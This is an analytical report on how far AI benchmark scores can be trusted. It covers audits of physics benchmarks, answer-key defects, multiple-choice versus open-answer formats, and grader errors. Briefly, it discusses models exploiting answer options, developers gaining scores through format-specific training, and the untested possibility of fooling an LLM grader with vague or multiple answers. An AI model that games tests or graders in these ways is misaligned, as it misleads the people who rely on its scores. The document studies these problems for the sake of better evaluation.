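Only 19 of the 308 cases (6%) were model errors. The total mixes two kinds of audit, so this percentage doesn't measure how often models get physics wrong. For four of the benchmarks, the auditors looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they looked at questions whether or not the model had failed them, and they had no record of the original grader's decisions on individual questions.

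The labels are also less certain than the table suggests. For four of the benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed only the failed questions, and they could see the model's response and a preliminary review written by AI. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and chose the same label for 71% of them. A third review settled the other 56. Most of those disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault, neither of which counts as a model error. But on 13 of the HLE questions, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. Even if all 13 were model errors, the model would be at fault for at most 21 of the 98 HLE failures.

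### How much of the rise on HLE-Physics is arithmetic

After the audit of HLE-Physics, Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 defective questions instead of repairing them, which left 116 of the 202. When they ran GPT-5.6-Sol again on those 116, its mean@4 rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

Dropping questions that a model fails raises its score even if nothing else changes. A mean@4 of 47.3% on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers. Dividing 95.5 by 116 gives 82%, which is higher than the score the model actually got. The smaller total could therefore explain the whole rise, even if the model got no credit for answers the old key had marked wrong.

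The actual score was lower than 82% partly because the model got a few of the dropped questions right. To choose questions for the audit, Ansari and colleagues gave the model up to five attempts at each, and sent a question to the reviewers only if every attempt failed. They measured the 47.3% in separate runs, where the model solved 113 questions at least once, compared with 104 in the selection runs. So it could sometimes solve at least nine of the audited questions.

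If the 86 questions are defective, they should not count against any model, and the score on the sound questions is the one to report. But nobody applied the same scrutiny to the 104 questions that the model passed, and some of those are probably defective too. CMT-Benchmark shows that a model can get credit on questions that experts reject. Auditors found fault with 30 of its 50 questions. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61% before the corrections, and the 20 sound questions could account for at most 40 percentage points of that, so at least a third of its attempts at the defective questions must have matched the original key.

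How much this matters for HLE-Physics depends on which mistake the auditors might have made. Counting the 104 passes and the four answers that the grader wrongly rejected, the model solved 108 of the 116 remaining questions at least once, or 93%. If the auditors had also examined the 104 passes and thrown out half of them, the score would have fallen only to 88% (56 of 64). If instead a quarter of the 86 dropped questions were sound and the model had got them wrong, putting those 22 back would lower the score to 78% (108 of 138).

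The result depends mostly on the verdicts about failed questions, which are the most open to bias. A reviewer who knows that a leading model failed a question five times has some reason to look for a fault, and a physicist who looks hard enough can find an unstated assumption in almost any problem. If the audit had included questions the model passed, without telling reviewers which were which, it would have shown how often they find fault with those questions too.

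Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, had experts from other research groups review 40 of the 380 multiple-choice questions in a bioengineering benchmark. They pooled the questions on which models had the highest and the lowest accuracy, and didn't tell the experts which set a question came from. The experts flagged 21 of the 40, and Ye and colleagues withheld those from the results. Reviewing both sets this way guards against finding fault only with the questions that models fail. However, the experts didn't review the other 340 questions, and the share they would flag there can't be inferred from the 21 in 40 at the extremes.

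### What this does to comparisons between models

The auditors examined only the HLE questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed, so the remaining set favors that model over others. If GPT-5.6-Sol matched an incorrect answer key and Claude Fable 5 gave the correct answer, the question was never audited, so it stays in the set and Fable 5 still loses a mark. If the models had swapped answers, the auditors would have examined the question and probably dropped it.

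The next table compares each model's new score with the score it would have had if its correct answers had stayed the same and only the total had shrunk from 202 to 116:

| Model | Original score | Same correct answers out of 116 | Score after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3% | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 81.9% | 75.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0% | 81.9% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.0% | 71.3% | 64.9% |

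All four fall short of the middle column, GPT-5.6-Sol by less than 4 points and the others by 6 to 9. We would expect this if the auditors had dropped more questions that the other models could answer. The three leading models were practically level before the audit, but afterwards GPT-5.6-Sol was 3 points ahead of Fable 5 and nearly 6 ahead of Kimi K3. Three points on 116 questions is only three or four questions, and chance variation between runs may explain some of that gap. The way Ansari and colleagues chose the questions also makes the new gaps poor evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol is better at physics. An audit meant to compare models should examine every question that at least one of them failed, or a random sample.

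Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after come from different sets of questions. They reply that in many cases the model had solved a dropped question correctly and the key was wrong, as with the star question, which the model answered with 2 − √2. This is a fair point, and it means that a model can also lose marks it deserved when questions are dropped. If GPT-5.6-Sol was right on all 86 dropped questions, its score on the full 202 should be around 90%. If it was right on none of them, the score should stay close to 50%. Finding the actual score would require repairing the questions and marking the answers again.

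### Repairing questions instead of dropping them

The CMT-Benchmark auditors repaired 29 of the 30 defective questions and dropped the other one. They used the same grader before and after the audit, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Dropping one question could have added little more than a point, so nearly all of the gain must come from the repaired questions and keys. This is much better evidence that bad questions had been lowering scores than the HLE result is.

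One repaired question gives an equation for a system of quantum spins, each of which can point up or down, and asks which of four statements are true. The original key was (a) and (c), while GPT-5.6-Sol chose (a) and (b). The auditor noticed that the question didn't specify whether the spins form a line or a grid, that (b) holds only without one of the magnetic fields, and that (c) is false unless it refers to a slightly different quantity. After the auditor clarified these points in the question, the correct answer became (a), (b) and (c), and the model gave it. The new key differs from both the old key and the model's first answer, so the auditor changed the question as well as correcting it.

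The repairs also changed the models' ranking. Kimi K3 had led CMT-Benchmark with 61.5%, half a point ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol, but it fell to third with 84.2% after the repairs. Fable 5 gained nearly 32 points and rose to second, 2 points behind GPT-5.6-Sol instead of 7.5. With 49 questions these differences are small, but they show that a flawed answer key doesn't lower every model's score equally.

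CritPt was harder to audit because its official answers are secret. The auditors had to solve the challenges themselves and use their own solutions as the answer key. They covered 56 of the 70 challenges because they lacked specialists for the rest. They repaired 19 and dropped two. One challenge, for example, was to find the energy of a magnetic model, but the question didn't specify which of two common definitions of spin it used. The two definitions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

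GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.5% on the 54 remaining CritPt challenges, whereas Artificial Analysis had measured 32.3% on all 70. Dropping 16 challenges can't explain the gap, because the model would have scored 67.5% on the full set even if it had failed all 16. The repairs can't explain much of it either, because the model already scored 82.6% on 56 challenges before anyone changed their wording. Most of the gap must come from the key, the grader or the way the testers ran the model. Ansari and colleagues suspect the grader, which had caused most of the false failures on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. But they could not see CritPt's official keys or its marks on individual challenges, so wrong keys are also possible. The test setup may also have contributed, since their run used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with tools.

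Their key also has weaknesses. A single specialist handled each challenge and could use AI tools, but was responsible for checking the result. If a specialist's tool and the tested model made the same mistake, it could have entered the key. Reassuringly, Anthropic got a similar result working separately. According to Ansari and colleagues, it had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts. However, Anthropic was testing its own model with its own corrections, so the best check would be a revision by CritPt's makers.

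### HLE-Diamond and CritPt v2

CritPt's creators revised the benchmark themselves in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Epoch AI describes them as a group of more than 50 physicists led by Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois. The new version, CritPt v2, still has 70 challenges. Seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis left those out of its main index and kept the other 40 as a "hard subset".

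The new scores largely support the Yale audit. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026), by one of the physicists behind the audit, noted in September that GPT-6 Astra scored at most 32% on the original CritPt. In October the same model scored 72% on the 40 challenges left after the 30 easiest were removed. If it can also reliably solve those 30, its score on the full set would be 84%, close to the 87.5% and 88.4% from the two outside audits. Part of the rise may come from the Python tool that models can use in the new test, but when CritPt's makers gave GPT-5 such a tool in 2025, its score rose by only five points.

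Removing the 30 challenges that the models always solved leaves more room for progress but, like HLE's original filter, makes any faulty questions a larger share of those that remain. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, an official server does the grading, and the 40 challenges are private. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the Yale audit on them.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI also produced HLE's successor in the index, HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Artificial Analysis found that both models score 78% on the reasoning questions, so the whole gap comes from the knowledge questions, where Opus 5.5 scores 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. The size of the gap therefore depends on the mix of questions, and it would shrink from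 4 points to 2.4 if 70% of them tested reasoning.

Mistakes in the answer key would also be hardest to find in the knowledge half, because nobody can check a question like the hummingbird one by redoing a calculation.

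## Experiments that ask the same question in two formats

The easiest way to isolate the effect of answer format is to give a model the same question twice, once with answer options and once without. The subject, difficulty and reference answer stay fixed, and only the format changes.

Even this design has weak points. Open answers need a different grader, which can make its own mistakes. Many questions don't make sense without their options ("Which of the following is ..."), so researchers have to leave them out, and the results apply only to the questions that remain. A model may also answer differently when asked the same question twice in the same format, so a few changed answers between formats prove little without a repeat run for comparison.

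### What blind guessing would add

Suppose a model can produce the right answer to a share a of the questions, and picks at random from k options on the rest. Its expected multiple-choice score, and the formula that recovers a from that score, are

$$\text{observed accuracy}=a+\frac{1-a}{k}\qquad\qquad a=\frac{k\times\text{observed accuracy}-1}{k-1}$$

On a five-option test, a model that knows 40% of the answers would guess correctly on one in five of the other 60%, which adds 12 points. Its score would be 52%, and putting 52% into the second formula gives back 40%.

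With five options, the bonus shrinks as models improve, from 16 points at a = 20% to 4 points at a = 80%, so a real improvement of 10 points raises the score by only 8. But blind guessing can't change the expected order of two models, because a higher a always gives a higher expected score.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about facts in the latest BBC reporting. On one day they asked 150 five-option questions both with and without the options, which gave 850 pairs of answers because one chatbot answered only 100 of the questions. The chatbots averaged 86.9% with the options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three LLM judges graded the answers. The formula for guessing lowers 86.9% to 83.6%, which is still about 13 points above the score without options.

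If adding options never made the chatbots miss a question they could answer without them, they picked the right option on about 55% of the questions they had otherwise failed, whereas blind guessing would give 20%. Suzgun and colleagues had instructed the model that wrote the questions to make the wrong options hard to eliminate. These are questions about finding a news report, so the 55% may not carry over to expert-level benchmarks, but the options clearly raised scores by much more than blind guessing would.

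### How options help a model

The simplest way for a model to score higher than the formula predicts is to eliminate wrong options. If the model that knows 40% of the answers can also rule out three of the five options on every other question, it guesses between the remaining two, and its score rises from 52% to 70%.

A model can also use the options to detect that it has made a mistake. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without the options, Gemma 3 27B left out the surroundings and answered 2.89 J/K. That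 value isn't among the ten options, so a model that sees them can detect the error and try something else. Chandak and colleagues found that models often do this, either reworking the problem or testing the options one by one. The electron question from the first section is less likely to expose a mistake this way, because a model that fails to square 0.60 will find 0.60 among the options.

A model could even answer the entropy question without any physics, since 0 is the only option without a unit. To see how common such patterns are, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question:

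| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder to guess than MMLU, but GPT-4 Turbo generated its extra wrong options, which seem easy to tell from the right ones. The table shows that the patterns exist, but models may not rely on them in an ordinary test. Before its special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

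Models sometimes reason their way to the right answer without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. They also read 180 explanations that three models wrote on ARC. Some relied on superficial clues, but more often the models recalled relevant facts, discarded false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When a model tried to reconstruct the question and got the answer right, its reconstruction matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it got the answer wrong.

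Balepur and colleagues conclude that scoring well from the options alone is not always a flaw, because models can do it by using knowledge the test was meant to measure. That conclusion is fair, provided the models' written explanations reflect how they chose. But people don't usually give a chatbot four candidate answers with their question, so a score that depends on those options will still overstate how often the chatbot can help.

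Scores also depend on when a model sees the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had no options. Part of that gap may come from the grading, because the strict program that marked the open answers could have rejected correct ones in an unexpected form. Nearly every model still did better with options than its open score plus random guessing would predict.

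But when models reasoned before seeing the options and then chose a letter, their multiple-choice scores still predicted their open-ended scores well. So most of the advantage of the multiple-choice format seems to come from reasoning about the options. This remedy is hard to apply to reasoning models, which may start reasoning again when the options appear.

### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the options. In answer matching, the model is given only the question and writes an answer, and a second model compares it with the reference answer, as HLE's LLM judge does. The second model doesn't need to be capable of solving the problem. On the entropy question, it only has to detect that 2.89 J/K differs from 0.

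To test the procedure, two of the researchers graded 800 answers to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 answers to GPQA Diamond, four for each of its 198 questions. They compared each answer with the reference, using web search and calculators where necessary. They kept only the questions they judged to be specific enough to answer without options and to have only one correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond.

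They measured agreement between graders with Scott's π:

$$\pi=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here P_o is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Percent agreement alone can mislead. If a model gets 70% of its answers right, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with an accurate human 70% of the time, but its π is about −0.18.

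On both benchmarks, the best matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice results agreed with the human grades much less. The researchers found the same pattern on MATH, a set of competition problems on which a program can check the open answers. They scored one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways and compared each result with the program's verdict:

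| Way of scoring | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, the model was marked correct on a question it had failed without options. Judging the options separately removes some shortcuts, but *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) suggests that this may have a drawback, because the model can no longer compare the options directly.

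The table is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The program and the matching model grade the same answer, whereas a multiple-choice test requires a new answer, so ordinary variation between attempts lowers its π. The agreement between two open attempts would be a better baseline. The human graders relied on the reference answers, so their agreement with the matching models shows that those models compare answers well, but it can't show that the reference answers are correct.

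Average scores, which vary less between attempts, also changed a great deal. Accuracy on the 126 GPQA Diamond questions fell by more than 20% when the options were removed, and the best model then scored 60%. Guessing blindly among four options on the questions it missed would raise that score to only 70%, so guessing explains only part of the drop.

Some of the 17 models also changed rank when they had to answer without options. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell sharply on GPQA Diamond, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the companies behind these three models had tuned them for chat, where people ask open questions. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

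### News questions and clinical cases

In the news study, by contrast, all six chatbots scored lower without answer options, but their ranking stayed the same under each of the three judges. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points and Grok 4 lost 13, while GPT-4o mini, the weakest, lost 22. Weaker models tended to lose more, so removing the options mostly widened the existing gaps.

In medicine, the effect of format was less consistent. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult patient cases, mostly in orthopaedics, and presented six of the cases in both multiple-choice and free-response formats. This gave 42 pairs of verdicts. In 16 pairs, the system passed in only one format, ten times in free response and six times in multiple choice. In two pairs, it passed in both.

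With 8 passes in multiple choice and 12 in free response, about 15 of the 42 verdicts would differ if results in the two formats were unrelated. So passing a case in one format barely predicted passing it in the other. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the format effect is real because the 95% confidence interval for the share of changed verdicts, 25% to 53%, excludes zero. That doesn't follow, because repeating a single format would also have changed some verdicts. Each system answered each version only once, and some gave different answers to the same case on different days.

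The standards for passing differed too. In multiple choice, a system had to pick the right option and interpret the images correctly. In free response, it had to give an answer that a specialist would accept as adequate care. The 10–6 split could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), and six of the ten came from a single cervical spine case.

ClinEdge better shows why answer options sometimes make a question harder. Several of its wrong options are plans that the AI systems had themselves proposed in free response, which makes them especially tempting. A system can also pass in free response by mentioning every reasonable plan, but in multiple choice it has to commit to one. But the options seemed to help on a case with several leg injuries, which four systems passed with options and two passed without them.

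### When the order of models changes

The guessing formula becomes more realistic if g, the share of otherwise unknown answers that a particular model gets right with the options, replaces 1/k:

$$\text{observed accuracy}=a+(1-a)g$$

If g is the same for every model, removing the options changes the scores but not their order. The order can change when g differs and the models are close. Suppose model A knows 50% of the answers and has a g of 25%, while model B knows 45% and has a g of 45%. A scores 62.5% in multiple choice and B about 70%, so B leads by 7 points but would trail by 5 without options. If A knew 70% of the answers, it would score 77.5% in multiple choice and lead in both formats.

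Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, show that models do differ in this way. They took groups of five related GPQA questions, put all 20 options into one list and asked the model to assign an answer to each question. A model that recognises the right answers should keep its score. One that picks the least bad of four options should do worse, because the list now contains plausible answers to the other questions. They ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting:

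| Model | Four options per question | One list of 20 options | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 81.2% | 7.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.5% | 50.8% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.8% | 56.6% | 8.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.7% | 40.7% | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 54.2% | 45.3% | 8.9 |

Each gpt-oss model starts level with a Gemini model or slightly ahead and ends up about 5 points behind. Eltahir and colleagues call the whole drop in scores "elimination credit", but part of it comes from fewer lucky guesses, since a blind guess now succeeds one time in 20 instead of one in four. By the guessing formula, this alone would lower both gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.6 Flash to about 55% or 56%. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored slightly higher than that, while gpt-oss-120b scored 5 points lower, which suggests that it had relied more on eliminating options. Even so, the two formats produced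 very similar rankings of all 11 models tested on GPQA, with a correlation of 0.94.

Training can create such differences. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote questions from six benchmarks, including GPQA, as multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. GLM4-9B scored 47.7% on the multiple-choice versions and 26.6% on the open ones, and it answered only 12% of the items correctly in all four formats. Extra training on multiple-choice questions raised its multiple-choice score to 53.2% but left its open score at 26.6%. Training on all four formats raised the open score to 34.2%. A developer who trains a model only on multiple-choice questions could therefore gain five points on a test like GPQA and overtake a rival, without improving the model's ability to answer questions when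 no options are given.

Models also change rank by chance when a test is small. On 126 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of more than 4 points, so some of the smaller moves in Chandak and colleagues' ranking may have nothing to do with format. Their ranking also covers 17 models, so it has many more pairs with similar scores that could swap places than the news study, which compared six chatbots. The ClinEdge systems passed between five and eight of its 32 cases, so their scores were too close to rank them reliably.

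### The case for keeping multiple choice

Multiple choice is still used despite these criticisms because it is easy to mark. In the physics audit described earlier, graders had rejected 95 correct answers. That error is much harder to make when the answer is a single letter. Anyone with the questions and the key can also repeat the marking exactly, without relying on an LLM judge that may be wrong.

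Some questions, such as those in ChemExplain, also cannot be answered without their answer options. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of the questions they considered for being too vague or having several correct answers, and the remainder leaned towards science and engineering. A benchmark that keeps only questions with one obvious answer without options will test less law, history and psychology.

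Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost about the same as multiple choice across their 17 models, and sometimes less. Models wrote longer responses when given options, and the extra text often cost more than having a second model compare two short answers.

Even with objective marking, two testers can report very different scores from the same questions and answer key. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) scored 22 models on the same multiple-choice questions in two ways. In one, the model saw the options and chose a letter. In the other, it was not shown the list of options, and its answer was the option whose text it gave the highest probability after the question. The models averaged 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by text on MMLU, but 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by text on HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a short description.

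Open answers are usually better for numbers and formulas, which a program can often check. For answers in words, there is good reason to report both formats, because Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the model that grades the answers by giving vague or multiple answers. They suggest that a high score only in answer matching should raise suspicion.

When only a multiple-choice score exists, a middling score leaves far more doubt than a high one about what the model could answer without the answer options. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, which the guessing correction lowers to 95.1%. If the model could pick the right option on 55% of the questions it couldn't otherwise answer, as the chatbots did in the news study, the figure would be about 92%. For a model that scores 60%, the same two assumptions give 47% and 11%.

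## How the grader changes the score

Removing the answer options prevents lucky guesses, but a grader then has to decide whether the model's own words, number or formula mean the same as the reference answer. It can make two mistakes. A false rejection marks a correct answer wrong, and a false acceptance marks a wrong answer correct. Every kind of grader makes both:

| Grader | Answer types | Typical false rejection | Typical false acceptance |
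|---|---|---|---|
| Option extraction | Options | The model writes out the option's text instead of its letter | The program picks up a stray letter |
| String match | Short numbers, names and codes | The model writes "United States" and the key has "USA" | The program searches the whole response for the key, and the model lists several answers |
| Numerical tolerance | Numbers | The model gives the correct value in another unit | The mistake is small enough to fall within the margin |
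| Symbolic equivalence | Numbers and formulas | The program can't read or simplify the formula | Two different formulas agree at the values the program tries |
| LLM judge with the key | All | The judge misses that two forms are equal | The judge accepts a vague or empty answer |
| Human expert | All | The expert doesn't recognise an unfamiliar form | The expert overlooks a small difference |

### Finding letters and matching strings

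Even a multiple-choice grader has to find the chosen letter in a response before scoring it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists the text patterns that its program tries in turn. One pattern looks for the word "answer", then a space or colon, then any letter. Taken literally, it would extract option D from "the answer depends on the temperature". To guard against such errors, GPT-4o mini also reads each response, and its reading takes priority over the program's. *General-Reasoner* (2025) found the opposite error, in which a rule-based program rejected correct multiple-choice answers when the model described the option in words.

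String matching can reject many correct answers, though it seldom accepts a wrong one. Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, running six models on six visual question answering (VQA) benchmarks with more than 41,000 short questions about images. When a model was asked which airline a photographed jet belonged to, string matching marked "Air France" wrong because the answer key had "Airfrance".

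An LLM judge then re-marked more than 37,000 rejected answers, using the question and the answer key but not the image. People checked 570 of its verdicts and agreed with 97.6% of its acceptances. On ST-VQA, where models read text in photographs, 28% to 48% of the answers that the four open-weight models had lost marks for were acceptable. Giving credit for these answers raised the models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. On a set of machine-written questions about charts, most of them with numerical or yes-or-no answers, at most 4% of the rejected answers were acceptable.

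The answer type explains part of this contrast. Across the benchmarks, 21% of rejections were false for numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers, compared with 36% for text read from an image and 39% for answers with several parts. The dataset explains more, accounting for 5.0% of the variation in whether a rejection was false, while dividing the answers into numbers and text accounted for 3.3%. Figures this small are normal for a yes-or-no outcome. Two equally large groups with false-rejection rates of 21% and 36%, for example, would give about 3%. The 3.3% and 5.0% can't be added together, because some datasets consist mostly of numbers. Datasets also differ in their matching rules and in how many forms of the answer they accept.

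The corrections changed the ranking of the four open-weight models on only two of the six benchmarks, each time by swapping two adjacent models. Better string rules, which stripped phrases such as "the answer is" and accepted more forms of the reference answer, recovered only 17% of the false rejections, so most of the rest need a grader that can compare meanings.

### When a number is close enough

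Suppose the electron question asked for the electron's lowest energy in a box 1 nanometre wide. The key is 0.376 eV (electronvolts). Here is how three common rules would mark four answers:

| Answer | Distance from key | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance | Both rounded to two figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.376 eV | 0 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 0.374 eV (the model rounded the physical constants) | 0.5% | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
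| 0.38 eV (the model rounded the result) | 1.1% | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 0.367 eV (the model swapped two digits) | 2.4% | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

The 5% rule accepts an answer that contains a real mistake, and the 1% rule rejects a correct answer that was rounded to two figures. The rounding rule accepts 0.38 but rejects 0.374, which is closer to the key, because the key rounds up to 0.38 and 0.374 rounds down to 0.37. None of these rules suits a question whose answer is a count. For example, if the key is 120, a 5% margin accepts every whole number from 114 to 126.

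Units cause larger errors. Suppose the correct answer is 0.376 eV. A program that reads only the number accepts "0.376" with no unit, which is fair if the question asked for electronvolts. It also accepts 0.376 joules, which is about 6 × 10¹⁸ times too large, and rejects 376 meV, which is correct. A stricter program that requires "eV" would also reject the bare number. The question writer can prevent most of these errors by stating the unit and the required precision.

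### Formulas and the rope tension

One PHYBench question has three balls on a smooth surface, tied together with a rope, and a fourth ball resting on top. Each ball weighs P, and the question asks for the tension T in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the key was (√6/18)P. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key:

$$T=\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}=\frac{\sqrt{6}\,P}{3\times 6}=\frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P\approx 0.136P$$

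PHYBench's rule-based grader gave the answer zero. According to *PHYBench* (2025), the grader uses SymPy to put both formulas into a standard form, then draws each as a tree of numbers, symbols and operations. It counts the fewest changes that would turn the key's tree into the model's, and divides by the number of nodes in the key's tree to get r. The score is

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}100 & r=0\\ 60-100r & 0<r<0.6\\ 0 & r\ge 0.6\end{cases}$$

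If the answer key's formula has 20 nodes and the model's formula is two changes away, r is 2/20, or 0.1, and the model gets 50 points. This partial credit gives more information per question. The PHYBench paper calculates that its 500 problems separate models as well as 1,500 problems marked simply right or wrong. But the score measures how similar two formulas look, so a formula made wrong by a single error can earn 50 points while a correct one can earn nothing. SymPy normally rewrites 1/(3√6) as √6/18 automatically, so the rope answer probably failed earlier, when the program tried to read the model's formula.

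Long answers give grading programs more chances to mark a correct answer wrong. On a PRISM-Physics question about a diver, GPT-5.6-Sol's answers to all four parts matched the key except for trivial differences, such as x(t) instead of x, but the grader gave it zero.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based graders for mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers the graders accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. At that rate, a perfect model would score 86%. The share of correct answers accepted fell to 78% on a harder set of problems. It also fell for stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers, so these graders may understate progress. The researchers relied on GPT-4o to decide which answers were correct, though its verdicts closely matched human judgments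 on a sample of 1,000.

Substituting numbers for the symbols avoids some of the difficulty. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a checker that evaluates both sides of an equation at sample values and compares the results. The choice of values matters, because the faulty electron formula with 8λ² in place of 4λ³ agrees with the correct one at λ = 2. The checker has separate outcomes for expressions it can't evaluate and for those that take too long. A grader that counts those cases as wrong will lower models' scores because of its own limits.

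### HLE's judge and FrontierMath's function

A model can give a correct answer in an unexpected form. On HLE, the grader has to recognise that the answer is correct, whereas FrontierMath requires the model to convert it to the expected form.

For its published results, HLE used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. The judge has to compare the model's final answer with the key and explain any meaningful difference, but it must not solve the problem or argue for a different answer. Phan and colleagues include an example in which the model's answer is a ratio of cotangents, the key contains only cosines, and a trigonometric identity is used to show that the two are equal.

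The prompt allows "a small margin of error for numerical problems" but doesn't define how small, so 0.38 eV could pass or fail. The judge must also answer no if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity, which can be too strict. One HLE question asks for the force between the ends of a polymer chain. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the same law as the answer key, with a minus sign to show the force is attractive. The judge marked it wrong, but the physicist who reviewed the case for Ansari and colleagues considered the sign a matter of convention.

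Judging errors may also have affected which questions entered HLE. GPT-4o marked the models' answers when contributors submitted questions, and the instructions to reviewers warned that it sometimes failed to match correct answers. If it wrongly rejected a model's answer to an easy question and no reviewer noticed, that question could pass the difficulty filter.

FrontierMath requires the model to return a Python object of a specified type, so Epoch AI's code can grade the answer without interpreting prose and gives the same verdict every time. But a model can solve the problem and still lose the mark through a programming mistake. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that this approach also limits which problems a benchmark can include. The paper's own benchmark of Olympiad problems uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and its verdicts are nearly identical to those of human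 graders.

Grading with code is safer when the answer is an integer or a formula that the model can return as an object. But code can't grade a translation of a tombstone inscription, which one question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) asks for.

### The same answers under two judges

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compares two LLM judges on the same responses. The researchers revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems, to make Omni-MATH-2. They set aside 247 problems that a judge can't mark against a short key, such as requests for a proof, and five models answered the other 4,181. One judge was Omni-Judge, which Omni-MATH's makers had trained for the task. The other was GPT-5 mini, with a prompt adapted from HLE's.

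| Model | Marked by Omni-Judge | Marked by GPT-5 mini | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +4.4 |

Changing the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first. Its score rose by 3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12 on the hardest quarter, so the judge had the largest effect on the problems meant to separate the best models.

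GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%, but its score barely changed because most of these disagreements cancelled out. The net change was only about 44 answers, so GPT-5 mini must have accepted roughly 190 that Omni-Judge rejected and rejected roughly 150 that Omni-Judge accepted.

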